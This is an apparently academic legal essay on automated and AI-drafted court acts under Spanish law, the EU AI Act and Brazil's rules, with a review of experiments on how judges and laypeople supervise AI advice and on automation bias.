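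Julià-Pijoan concludes from this that writing such code is a way of legislating, with instructions addressed to a machine. Under article 149.1.6 of the constitution, only the central State may legislate on procedure, except for adaptations that a region's own substantive law makes necessary. On his argument, the regions that supply their own court software may not design their own automated acts, because the State must decide how the code expresses the law.

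Julià-Pijoan argues that the issue is who has the power to define and guarantee that a program matches the law. This is his answer to the objection a region might raise, that software is equipment, like desks and computers, and that a program which applies the law correctly changes nothing. He cites decisions in which the Constitutional Court rejected regional laws that merely repeated the State's procedural rules. He also reports a similar dispute in administrative law, where Andrés Boix Palop treats the algorithms that public authorities use for decisions as regulations, while Alejandro Huergo Lora regards them as technical instruments.

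The case for a single national version is strong. If one region's program accepted unsigned invoices and another's refused them, creditors would face different procedural law depending on where they sued. But if writing the code is procedural legislation, as this argument implies, a government department should not write it either, yet Julià-Pijoan accepts a directorate of the justice ministry as the competent body. Article 58 also allows the committee that coordinates electronic justice to define the specifications and programming, and the regions sit on that committee.

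A more modest version would avoid these problems. Code fixes one interpretation for a very large number of cases, so it deserves the same kind of scrutiny as a regulation, whether or not it is legislation. Julià-Pijoan's practical proposals fit this version well. The designers would have to justify in advance that the act is suitable for automation and verify that the code reproduces the law exactly. Judges, prosecutors, lawyers and academics could comment on the design, and the ministry would then approve the tool in a formal decision that people could challenge. But code can reproduce the law exactly only where the law is clear. Where it is ambiguous, the programmers have to choose a meaning, and those consulted could object to that choice when they comment on the design.

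### Whose act it is

Some scholars doubt that an automated act is a procedural act in the ordinary sense, because no human will produces it, and have suggested a new category. Julià-Pijoan disagrees, arguing that a party who appeals makes a free choice, but a court that demands payment from a debtor carries out a legal duty. A higher court reviewing the demand checks matters such as competence, form and time limits, not what the official privately wanted. The act belongs to the court as an institution, and automation changes only how the court carries it out.

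Article 25 of the decree-law supports this view by allowing administrations to use an electronic seal or a secure verification code to identify the court responsible for an automated act. Julià-Pijoan also finds some support in case law, including a Supreme Court judgment of September 2025. The practical benefit for a debtor is being able to contest a faulty demand as the court's own act, without having to pursue a software company.

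His argument works best where the law allows only one correct result. A judge choosing between two witnesses is also performing a legal duty, but the parties are entitled to that judge's own assessment, which a court seal on a machine's answer would not provide. Attributing automated acts to the court is therefore convincing only as long as the limit on interpretation holds. It also does not settle which person is responsible for a mistake, because a seal identifies only an institution, whereas a judge or clerk who validates an assisted act takes responsibility for it.

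### How the AI Act classifies court software

Spain's decree-law distinguishes acts by whether a person takes part, whereas the EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. Annex III, point 8(a) of the Act lists AI that helps judges with facts and law as high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises them, human involvement does not affect this classification, so a drafting tool is high-risk even if a judge rewrites every draft.

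The European Commission does not classify ancillary tasks as high-risk. These include checking powers of attorney, which matches one of the examples in article 56.2. Transcribing a hearing is not high-risk either, even though the transcript may become evidence and mistakes in it may affect someone's rights. The classification may change if the system also picks out the key arguments for the judge.

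Other systems fall, or may fall, within point 8(a) but are exempt under article 6(3) because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. One example is a tool that sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified the registration but kept both duties.

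A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk category by dividing a system into harmless parts. The European Commission gives the example of a tool for repetitive cases that extracts facts, groups similar claims, finds earlier decisions and suggests text for the ruling. The part that extracts and groups facts could be exempt on its own, but the Commission assesses the combined system, which is high-risk. By the same reasoning, AI that reads invoices inside a payment-order system would be assessed together with the part that drafts the order.

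These examples reflect the Commission's interpretation, which does not bind the courts. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The high-risk duties begin to apply to the administration of justice on 2 December 2027, but this will make little immediate difference to many courts. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a system already in service by then comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. The grace period covers a whole type and model, so other courts could install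 the same tool during that time on the same terms.

### Brazil's risk categories

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which governs AI in Brazil's courts, took effect 120 days after publication and gave courts twelve months from publication to adapt existing projects. It bans some systems and divides the rest into high and low risk.

Courts may not use AI whose results a person cannot review or change. They also may not use AI to predict reoffending from someone's personality or behaviour as a ground for a decision, to rank people by how plausible their claims or testimony are, or to recognise emotions from biometric data.

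High-risk uses include weighing evidence in contested cases, classifying facts as crimes and reaching conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts. Systems for these purposes need regular audits and continuous monitoring. The court that develops or buys a system classifies it, and a national committee can change the classification.

The resolution classes routine procedural acts as low-risk, provided that a responsible person supervises the system. It describes supervision as periodic and lets courts adjust it to the level of automation, so the supervisor probably need not approve each act. The resolution would then allow something like Spain's automated acts, but with a supervisor, whom article 56 does not mention.

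Brazil and the EU differ most on drafting. In Brazil, a tool that produces text to help a judge write a ruling is low-risk if it follows the judge's instructions and the judge supervises the work and settles the final version. In the EU, a tool that drafts the reasoning of a judgment is high-risk whatever the judge does with the draft. The Brazilian approach rightly distinguishes a judge who decides first and then has AI write up the decision from one who asks AI for the answer. But the same program can be used either way, and the court has to classify it before knowing how each judge will use it.

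### Automation outside the AI rules

Neither Brazil's resolution nor the AI Act is likely to cover a simple rule-based program. The resolution defines AI as a system that processes data to generate "probable and coherent" results, which does not describe a calculator that counts twenty working days. The AI Act excludes purely rule-based software, so Julià-Pijoan concludes that the automated acts he describes fall outside it and, for now, have no specific regulation. He would extend the remit of Spain's AI supervisory agency to cover them.

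The boundary is less clear than he suggests. The 2026 amendments added an annex that sorts AI systems into technical categories for the bodies that certify them, and one category covers "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems". Expert systems also work from rules that people wrote, but they can combine those rules to reach conclusions that nobody entered directly. A program that checks three boxes on a claim form is almost certainly outside the Act, but one that works through several hundred linked rules to decide whether a debt is due might be inside it.

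The same court act can come under very different rules depending on the type of software that produces it. An AI system that drafts payment orders is high-risk under the AI Act. A program with fixed rules could do much of the same job, and its supplier would probably have no duties under the Act. There is good reason to be stricter with trained models, because their errors are harder to predict and explain. But a debtor who receives a wrong payment order has twenty days to respond in either case. If the order came from fixed rules, the debtor's protection depends on the decree-law, ordinary procedural law and general data-protection law.

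## When a judge's approval turns a draft into a decision

A drafting tool can produce the full text of a judgment, with facts, reasons and an order to pay, but under article 57.2 of the Spanish decree-law the text becomes a ruling only when the competent official validates it. Validation means adopting the text as an official act and taking responsibility for it.

### What validation requires

Article 57.3, in the consolidated text from the Boletín Oficial del Estado, sets several conditions. The official must validate the final text, so approving an early version does not cover changes the software makes afterwards. The matter must fall within that official's powers. If a tool drafts a refusal of a creditor's claim, the clerk still has to pass the case to the judge, however good the draft is. The official acts under their own responsibility and must sign or authenticate the text as the law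 prescribes. The ruling must also meet the ordinary requirements of procedural law, so a judgment that does not address one of the debtor's defences is equally defective whether AI or the judge drafted it.

The article does not specify how carefully the official must read. A judge could meet its formal conditions by opening a draft and signing it ten seconds later. Spain's judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, closed this gap for judges in Instruction 2/2026, which requires their review and validation to be "personal, complete and critical". The instruction also bans judges from putting AI-generated content into a ruling without such a review.

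The council does not define the three adjectives. "Personal" presumably means that a judge can't leave the review to an assistant. "Complete" is harder to interpret. Suppose a draft judgment states that the debtor did not dispute the interest rate, but a letter in the file does dispute it. A judge could read every word of the draft and find nothing wrong. A complete review must therefore cover the parts of the file that the draft relies on or should have relied on. This limits how much time a drafting tool can save. If a judge normally spends twenty minutes reading a file and forty writing the judgment, the tool can save some of the writing time but should save little of the reading time.

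The 2025 CEPEJ guidelines help clarify the term "critical" by asking judges to take a critical and sometimes dissenting attitude to what the system proposes. They also warn of a "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by a tool stops consulting the original case-law databases and the documents behind its summaries.

The Spanish instruction also lets judges use AI for summaries and internal working drafts, but only if these decide nothing and do not replace the judge's own writing of the ruling. A separate provision permits AI drafts of rulings, subject to stricter review, and a judge cannot avoid that review by calling a draft judgment a working note.

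Prosecutors and clerks also validate drafts under article 57.3, but the instruction covers only judges. Spain's 2024 policy on AI in the justice system requires human review of any content that directly or indirectly affects people's rights. That gives a debtor some protection when a clerk validates a draft, though the council's summary of the policy doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

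According to the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, Brazil's Resolution 615 bars judges from using generative AI as an autonomous means of deciding without the judge's guidance, interpretation, verification and review. Guidance comes before the draft exists, so the Brazilian duty starts earlier than the Spanish one. Judges also remain fully responsible for the information in their decisions, which would include a precedent that the tool invented.

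The resolution also requires the software to let users examine the generated content in detail, along with the data, premises and method behind it. Spanish judges must review the draft critically, but article 57 gives them no equivalent right to see how the tool reached it. Spain is stricter about breaches, for which its judges may face liability. Brazil's national AI committee monitors breaches "without disciplinary character", but it can report them to the body with disciplinary powers.

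### The argument against delegating judgment

All these rules assume that a judge may accept help with a decision but may not hand the decision over. The argument for that position has four premises:

1. The law gives the power to judge only to judges.
2. Judging consists of establishing the facts, choosing and interpreting the law, and applying it to those facts.
3. Whoever does this must be answerable for the result, and software cannot be.
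4. AI cannot weigh evidence or interpret new law well enough.

The first three premises concern authority. If they are true, a judge may not delegate the decision even to a system that never makes mistakes. The fourth concerns ability, and better software could make it false.

The description of judging in the second premise comes from the preamble to the Spanish instruction. It does not list writing, so under that description a judge who has already decided a case could have AI put the reasons into words without delegating any judgment. In practice, writing can change the decision, because judges sometimes find as they write that their reasons do not support the result. A judge who receives fluent reasons for a provisional conclusion loses that test unless reviewing the draft replaces it.

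The third premise, answerability, does not by itself explain why a particular judge has to decide. Software cannot face discipline or pay compensation, but an institution can, and a Spanish court already answers as an institution for its automated acts. The need for a particular judge depends on the first premise and on the parties' right to have their case assessed by the judge who heard them.

Three consecutive paragraphs of the CEPEJ guidelines would limit AI's role in judging because of its limited abilities, and only the last also gives a reason based on who should decide. Paragraph 24 opposes letting large language models replace a judge's assessment of evidence, because generative AI cannot develop causal logic. Paragraph 25 would keep decisions under human control and AI away from novel questions of interpretation, on the ground that AI has no intrinsic understanding of what is true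 or false. Paragraph 26, on whether laws comply with the constitution or with treaties, also claims that this work exceeds AI's current capabilities, but adds that the question would belong to human judgment even if AI improved, since it affects how citizens have decided to govern themselves.

Only paragraph 26 therefore gives a reason that would still apply to better models. If a future system could reason reliably about causes, the stated reason for keeping it from assessing evidence would disappear. The prohibition would remain, because paragraph 55 reserves evidence, legal reasoning and decisions to judges without relying on claims about what AI can do. The guidelines would be stronger if paragraphs 24 and 25 also avoided relying on such claims.

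Legal scholars also base their arguments on what models can do. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". Because they say "yet", their claim needs retesting as models change.

### Experiments comparing models with judges

Some of the weakest results come from *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examining committee expected more than 90%. GPT-4.1 was over 97% accurate at extracting formal details such as dates and parties, but all three models were seriously deficient in substantive analysis. The committee also noticed that the best outputs looked so much like authentic judicial documents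 that a non-expert might think a professional had drafted them. This is a problem for validation, because a hurried reader may take a professional style as a sign of sound reasoning.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's answers, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, while the judges had been swayed by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model respond more like the judges, but none worked.

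Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested the more ordinary question of which US state's law applies to a car accident. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech trade-press report, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and o4-mini 79%. GPT-4.1, one of the models that did poorly in the Polish exam, scored 50%. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 suggests that the Polish results are a poor guide to newer models.

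The 52% does not mean that the judges were wrong almost half the time. Some legal tests are firm rules, but others are standards, which allow a judge to depart from the expected answer to avoid an unjust result. Posner and Saran regard this freedom as a strength of human judges. But some of the judges' departures were mistakes. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that the judges had been inconsistent and had occasionally got facts or law wrong.

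Sentencing involves more discretion. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and the study infers from this that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately.

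The finding on consistency matters because two people who commit the same offence should not receive very different sentences just because they came before different judges. The inference about accuracy is doubtful. Suppose three judges impose 4, 6 and 11 years. Their average is 7, and their sentences differ from it by about 2.7 years on average. A model that always answers 8 is only one year away. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the first judge was exactly right and the model is 4 years too high. A model close to the average is typical, but it is accurate only if the average is right.

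Models also have biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5. They showed a weaker "halo effect" from prestige than people do, but a stronger "virtuous victim effect", the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have been wronged. Results differed between models and between runs of the same model, and some models occasionally refused to answer. The researchers concluded that these problems limit the models' immediate use in courts. A model can apparently be unaffected by sympathy when a rule determines the answer but still be influenced by it when judging a person's character.

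A model might also favour whichever side argues better. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports on a study that found AI "judges" can be "very persuadable". Good advocacy sways human judges too, but a lawyer who knows which model a court uses could test hundreds of versions of an argument on it before filing.

Together, the experiments refute a broad version of the ability premise. The best models can apply a clear rule to settled facts at least as reliably as federal judges. The experiments show much less about weighing evidence, because in the studies of war crimes, car accidents and sentencing the researchers supplied the facts. No model had to decide which of two witnesses was lying, or notice that a document was missing. Nor did these studies test models on a statute so new that no court had interpreted it. Whether AI can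 do those tasks, which are the ones in the fourth premise, remains unproven.

### If AI could judge well

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, starts by assuming that AI could reproduce human legal reasoning perfectly. He calls accuracy, bias and transparency "easy" problems because people can at least imagine solutions to them. The hard problem is whether law made by a machine would be as legitimate as law made by humans. He gives the example of a woman who contests a fine in a small-claims court. An AI system could process her statement and return a correct decision, but he argues that a hearing should also give her someone who listens to her, explains how her arguments counted, and takes responsibility for the reasons.

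Avery argues that proper procedure explains why a ruling is valid but not why the people it governs should accept it. Avery is answering the objection, raised in a footnote, that a legal text gets its authority from the procedure that produced it, so a ruling issued in the proper form by an authorised official is law, whoever or whatever wrote it. The two Spanish texts reflect the same distinction. Article 57.3 makes a ruling valid through the right official's validation and signature, while the instruction requires a critical review, which comes closer to ensuring that a person has considered the litigant's case.

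Avery's argument is strongest where a party has something to say, and a debtor who never answers a payment demand presents no argument. More automation is therefore easiest to accept in undisputed, document-based cases. CEPEJ proposes payment orders, small fixed claims and standardised fines as pilot projects, and asks for full human judicial intervention where a case involves minors, fundamental rights or loss of liberty. However, a debtor who does not answer may have nothing to say or may never have received the demand, and a person who looks at the file has some chance of noticing the difference.

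Posner has another reason for keeping a person in charge. He said in his lecture that when a case is too close to call, he would want a person rather than a model to flip the coin, "so we can argue about it". He also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what led to its result. This matters less for an assisted ruling if the judge tests the reasons and accepts them, because they then become the judge's own, whatever produced them. But if the judge signs without reading, the ruling contains reasons that nobody holds.

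### Approval in name only

*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "simulated judgments" for opinions that a language model helps to write while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control" and responsibility. Epistemic control here means that the judge, not the model, decides what is true and what the law requires. A judge can lose this control and still be responsible for the opinion, in which case the approval is only nominal.

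Avery describes a relatively safe use of AI. In 2023 Colin Birss, a judge of the English Court of Appeal, said that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put its paragraph in his judgment. Because he already knew the answer and had been about to write much the same thing, he could recognise a mistake at once. A judge unfamiliar with the field would have to check the answer against legal sources to have the same control.

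Outsiders can rarely tell a judge who checked a draft from one who simply approved it. An unchanged draft proves little, since a careful judge would also leave a correct draft alone. Speed is better evidence, but it depends on the case. One minute may be enough to check a one-page invoice against a claim between two companies, but it is plainly too short for a thirty-page consumer credit contract. The most useful test is whether the judge would have noticed an error in the draft. A judge who never opened the file could not have noticed a missing defence, even if this draft happened to be right. Experiments on human supervisors can measure how often people notice such errors.

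An appeal court may be unable to tell how a trial judge used AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports on a February 2026 opinion in a Texas election-law dispute. The trial judge had told a newspaper that he used AI as an adjunct to his work on a Texas election-law case, but the appeal court could not say whether it was the case under appeal. The court quoted a US senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource their decisions. Because the record contained nothing about the judge's use of AI, the court could express concern but could not examine what he had done.

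### Whether an unread draft is an automated decision

The Spanish instruction provides that AI drafts never count as automated decisions. That is accurate when the judge reviews the draft properly, but a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice casts doubt on whether it holds when the judge signs the draft unread.

In December 2023 the Court decided the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from the agency. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the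 lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would not count as having decided anything and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

An unread draft closely resembles the score in SCHUFA. The lender was formally free to ignore the score, just as a judge is free to rewrite a draft, but the Court still treated the score as the decision. An unread draft determines the result more fully than a score does, because it also supplies the reasons and the order. Part of the concern about a gap applies here too, since a judge using a tool supplied by a ministry may be no better able to explain its output than the lender was to explain the score.

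A judge can check a draft against the whole file, whereas a lender that receives only a score has little to check it against. A judge who reads the file and agrees with the draft has made a decision, even if the draft was influential, and the reasoning in SCHUFA should not apply. The lender in SCHUFA also relied on scores as a settled practice, and a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If a judge who normally reads drafts approved a single one unread, it would be much harder to bring that case under the ruling, and harder still to prove that the draft had not been read.

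SCHUFA did not concern courts, so applying it to them requires an argument. The better view is that it covers a practice of signing drafts unread. The council's contrary statement cannot settle the point, because a national judicial council cannot change the meaning of an EU regulation. Spain also could not easily rely on the exception in article 22 for automated decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, because article 57 of the decree-law authorises drafts and expressly denies them the force of a ruling.

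Under the GDPR, a debtor would gain the right to obtain human intervention, express their view, contest the decision and receive information about the logic involved. An ordinary appeal may already provide most of this, but not the information. The GDPR protects only individuals, so a small company with the same debt would gain nothing. A separate directive covers criminal cases.

### What a signature settles

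A defender of the present rules could argue that this inquiry is unnecessary because a judge who signs a ruling is responsible for it, whether or not the judge read the text. Both Spain and Brazil take this position on responsibility, and it has advantages. A bailiff who enforces a judgment needs to know that it is valid and cannot investigate how carefully the judge reviewed it. If a party could undo a ruling by showing that the judge had read it too quickly, most losing parties would try. Judges have also long signed text drafted by assistants, and nobody treats those rulings as the assistants' decisions.

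Signing a draft unread is more worrying when AI wrote it than when an assistant did. An assistant with legal training has normally studied the file, whereas possibly nobody with such training has studied it before the judge signs an AI draft. An assistant can also warn the judge that a point was difficult, while a drafting tool may state guesses and certainties in the same confident tone.

Responsibility also takes effect mostly after an error has been made. The prospect of discipline may make judges read more carefully, and CEPEJ would have the State pay for harm caused by judicial errors or failures of generative AI, but neither gives the debtor the considered decision they were entitled to. A judge can also be fully responsible for an error that they could not have found even by reading the draft carefully, such as the omission of a precedent the tool failed to retrieve.

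The law should therefore keep the signature as a good way to identify who must answer for a ruling, but it is poor evidence that anyone examined the draft. A debtor who suspects that nobody did would need other facts, such as when the system generated the text, which documents the judge opened, and how long passed before the judge signed.

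## How well people supervise automated advice

Rules that rely on validation assume that people usually notice a tool's mistakes and correct them. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on laypeople, law students and judges, with mixed results.

### Automation bias and justified reliance

Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion too readily. It includes discounting information that contradicts the suggestion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on two kinds of error that the bias can produce. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when a clerk approves a draft with the wrong interest rate. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag, such as when a clerk never checks the debtor's address because the software gave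 no warning. People can also rely too little on a good tool, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

People may accept most automated advice because most of it is correct, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove automation bias. To separate bias from justified reliance, researchers need to know which advice was wrong and how people would have done without it. Automation bias does the most damage when people accept wrong advice on questions they would have answered correctly alone, and reliance is useful when correct advice prevents a mistake they would have made.

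Reliance is also easier to justify when people can check the result. *AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings* (Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna, 2024) gives the example of speech-to-text software. A judge does not need to understand how it turns sounds into words, because the judge knows what was said and can compare it with the text. In many Italian courts, judges dictate the minutes of a hearing while lawyers and parties read them on a second screen and ask for corrections. Judges cannot check a draft judgment by such a quick comparison.

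### Experiments with wrong advice

One safeguard is to have people decide before they see the tool's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 150 people in an online sample from Spain each judged three criminal cases. For each case, they read seven witness statements, which pointed either all towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and incorrectly in the third.

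Some participants saw the rating first, while others gave their own judgment first. In the third case, where the rating was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the rating. The participants who judged first then saw the rating and could confirm or change their judgment. After that, only 43.2% of them were correct, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group.

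Only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first adopted the wrong rating. Another 32 gave the correct answer, and the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. The wrong advice seems to have made people doubt their own view more often than it made them follow it. A judge affected in the same way might refuse to sign a wrong draft but still weaken a sound conclusion.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries. They judged guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases, three of which came with wrong ratings. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the wrong rating averaged 18.1, and people who had seen it averaged 28.2. Judging a case before seeing its rating again failed to protect people's final answers from the wrong ratings. Once both groups had seen the ratings, 31.3% of those who judged first got all three wrongly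 rated cases right, against 29.5% of the others.

These participants were laypeople deciding invented cases with a tool that gave no reasons and was wrong a third of the time. Judges have more training and more at stake, which should help them resist bad advice, but a draft judgment includes reasons, which may make a wrong answer more convincing. The experiments are better evidence about the order of the steps than about how often a judge would sign a wrong draft.

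In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied a task much closer to the Spanish payment order. When a debtor does not respond to a claim in Los Angeles, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which companies that buy debts had obtained such judgments. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them and reduced the amount in 10%. Other errors, which the creditor should have corrected before judgment, appeared in 32%. Human reviewers working without AI were therefore missing many errors.

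The researchers then built an assistant using GPT-4.1. For each of seven requirements, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the relevant passages from the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time.

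The results for defective cases are less certain, because there were few of them. Students with the assistant rejected 82% of the cases that the court should have refused, compared with 73% for students without it, but there were only 11 such reviews in each group. When a creditor had asked for too much, students with the assistant caught 94% of 18 such defects, compared with 61% for students without it. For defects in the debtor's address, they caught 63% of 19, compared with 68%, a difference of one case that could easily be chance.

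Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students had avoided. This shows automation bias, though the benefit from correct advice was larger. The result is encouraging for courts that want help checking documents. It is weaker evidence about full drafts, because the students answered a fixed list of questions and could not overlook an issue just because the tool had left it out. They also had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff usually have four.

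### A trial with working judges

In the largest experiment with generative AI in courts, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT, a chatbot linked to Pakistani judgments and statutes, and training on how to use it. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course.

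Judges trained on the tool sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, while those who had the tool but took only the general course sent about 25 more. Courts where more judges had received the tool and the training also resolved more cases. In a district with a typical share of such judges, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The appeal rate did not rise.

The researchers also used a language model to compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the trial began. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges trained on the tool and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of the comparisons, and their pooled assessment matched the model's 70.6% of the time.

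None of these measures shows how often judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. An appeal depends on a losing party who notices an error and can afford to challenge it, and reversals by higher courts will take years to appear in the data. About a fifth of the prompts were for substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from the judge, where an undetected mistake could do the most harm. The trial is good evidence that judges can resolve more cases with such a tool without an obvious loss of quality, but it does not show whether the judges' review maintained that quality.

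### Judges and officials given risk scores

Courts have much longer experience with risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Most of these tools use older statistical methods, often a simple points system. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research from 2010 to 2025, mainly from the United States, and found that risk scores had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

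The first randomised field trial, analysed in papers from 2023 and 2025, had a sample of 1,891. Judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. A 2024 study of Virginia found that sentencing recommendations became less influential over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

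A court cannot tell how well judges supervise an algorithm just by counting how often they override it, though. A 2025 study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. They seemed to make good use of information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Other judges did worse, partly because they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address.

Two figures from Catalonia, however, together seem to show officials approving bad advice almost automatically. Prisons there use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. Yet only about 18% of the inmates whom the tool classified as high-risk went on to reoffend, according to an official report from 2015.

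These figures do not quite show that, because the 18% covers only inmates in the high-risk group, while the 3.2% covers officials' use of the tool in general. If the tool rated most inmates as low-risk and was usually right about them, a high rate of agreement would be reasonable. Some officials may also have disagreed with RisCanvi but left its score unchanged because a second person has to validate any change. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

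Evidence about how judges treat risk scores is also a poor guide to how they treat draft decisions. Ignoring a score adds no writing, but a judge who rejects a draft loses the time it would have saved. A draft also supplies a result and the reasons for it, whereas a score is only one of many facts the judge considers. Judges who resist scores may therefore still accept drafts too readily.

Field trials could also understate how much a tool would influence judges if it were used in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a theoretical model of a judge who responds more to recommendations when they appear in a larger share of cases. If real judges behave this way, a trial that provides advice in only some cases will make them look more independent than they would be if they received it in every case. The effect still needs to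 be tested on judges.

### When oversight protects the tool

In a 2022 article, Ben Green argued that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can legitimise flawed tools. If people cannot reliably catch a tool's errors, requiring them to supervise it offers false reassurance. The agency can point to the supervisor to justify adopting the tool, then blame that person when it goes wrong. Agudo and colleagues cite Green for the claim that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

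A court could easily make a judge responsible for errors that the judge has little time to catch. Suppose a ministry buys a drafting tool that often misreads interest clauses. Whenever someone criticizes the tool, the ministry replies that a judge reviews each draft. The judge has 40 drafts to review in a day and misses one of the errors. The judge is responsible for the ruling, while the people who chose the tool and set the workload can say that the safeguard was in place.

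One reply is that supervision fails under particular conditions, which courts can change. In the Los Angeles study, people with quotations from the file and enough time made better decisions than people working alone. The audit also showed that unaided review can be poor, which is a bad reason to reject a tool that would improve it. The researchers sampled 92 requests for default judgment. Six had defects serious enough to require refusal, and the court had granted all six.

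That reply answers the claim that people can't supervise well, but only partly answers Green's concern about responsibility. Good conditions cost money, and a court that bought a tool to clear a backlog has a reason to use the saved time for more cases. The objection is therefore most serious where human review is the main safeguard and nobody has measured how well it works. Before relying on judges to catch a tool's mistakes, a court should test how many they catch under their normal workload. The people who choose the tool and set the workload should also be accountable for the result.

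### Ways to improve scrutiny

Some experiments support having people make their own judgment before they see the automated output. *Trusting the Tool* calls this a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think before they can rely on advice. Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas, works roughly this way when AI drafts his rulings. He told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that he does his own preparation and uses AI as "an extra set of eyes".

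The Spanish experiments suggest that forming a judgment first is not enough, because people who had judged correctly still changed their answers after seeing wrong advice. A judge could write down a provisional result and the main reasons before opening the draft, then go back to the file wherever the draft differs. The note could be private, so the judge would not have to justify rejecting the draft to anyone. Agudo and colleagues go further and suggest that a person should decide first and the AI should give a second opinion, with another person or a committee settling any disagreement. That might suit a serious criminal case, but it would cost too much for thousands of undisputed debts.

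Training can change how judges use a tool. In Pakistan, judges with specific training used JudgeGPT more to improve and summarise text, and less for open legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. CEPEJ recommends that judges learn where models tend to fail and develop criteria for when to use them. This advice seems sensible, but the Pakistani trial did not test whether training helps people notice errors.

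*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India. Those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked citations more often. The experience may have made them more careful, or careful students may find more fabrications. The same paper tested legal AI and found a "high-confidence error rate" that peaked at 31.7%. The AI had particular trouble with recent changes to statutes. Judges should therefore learn not to assume that a confident answer is reliable.

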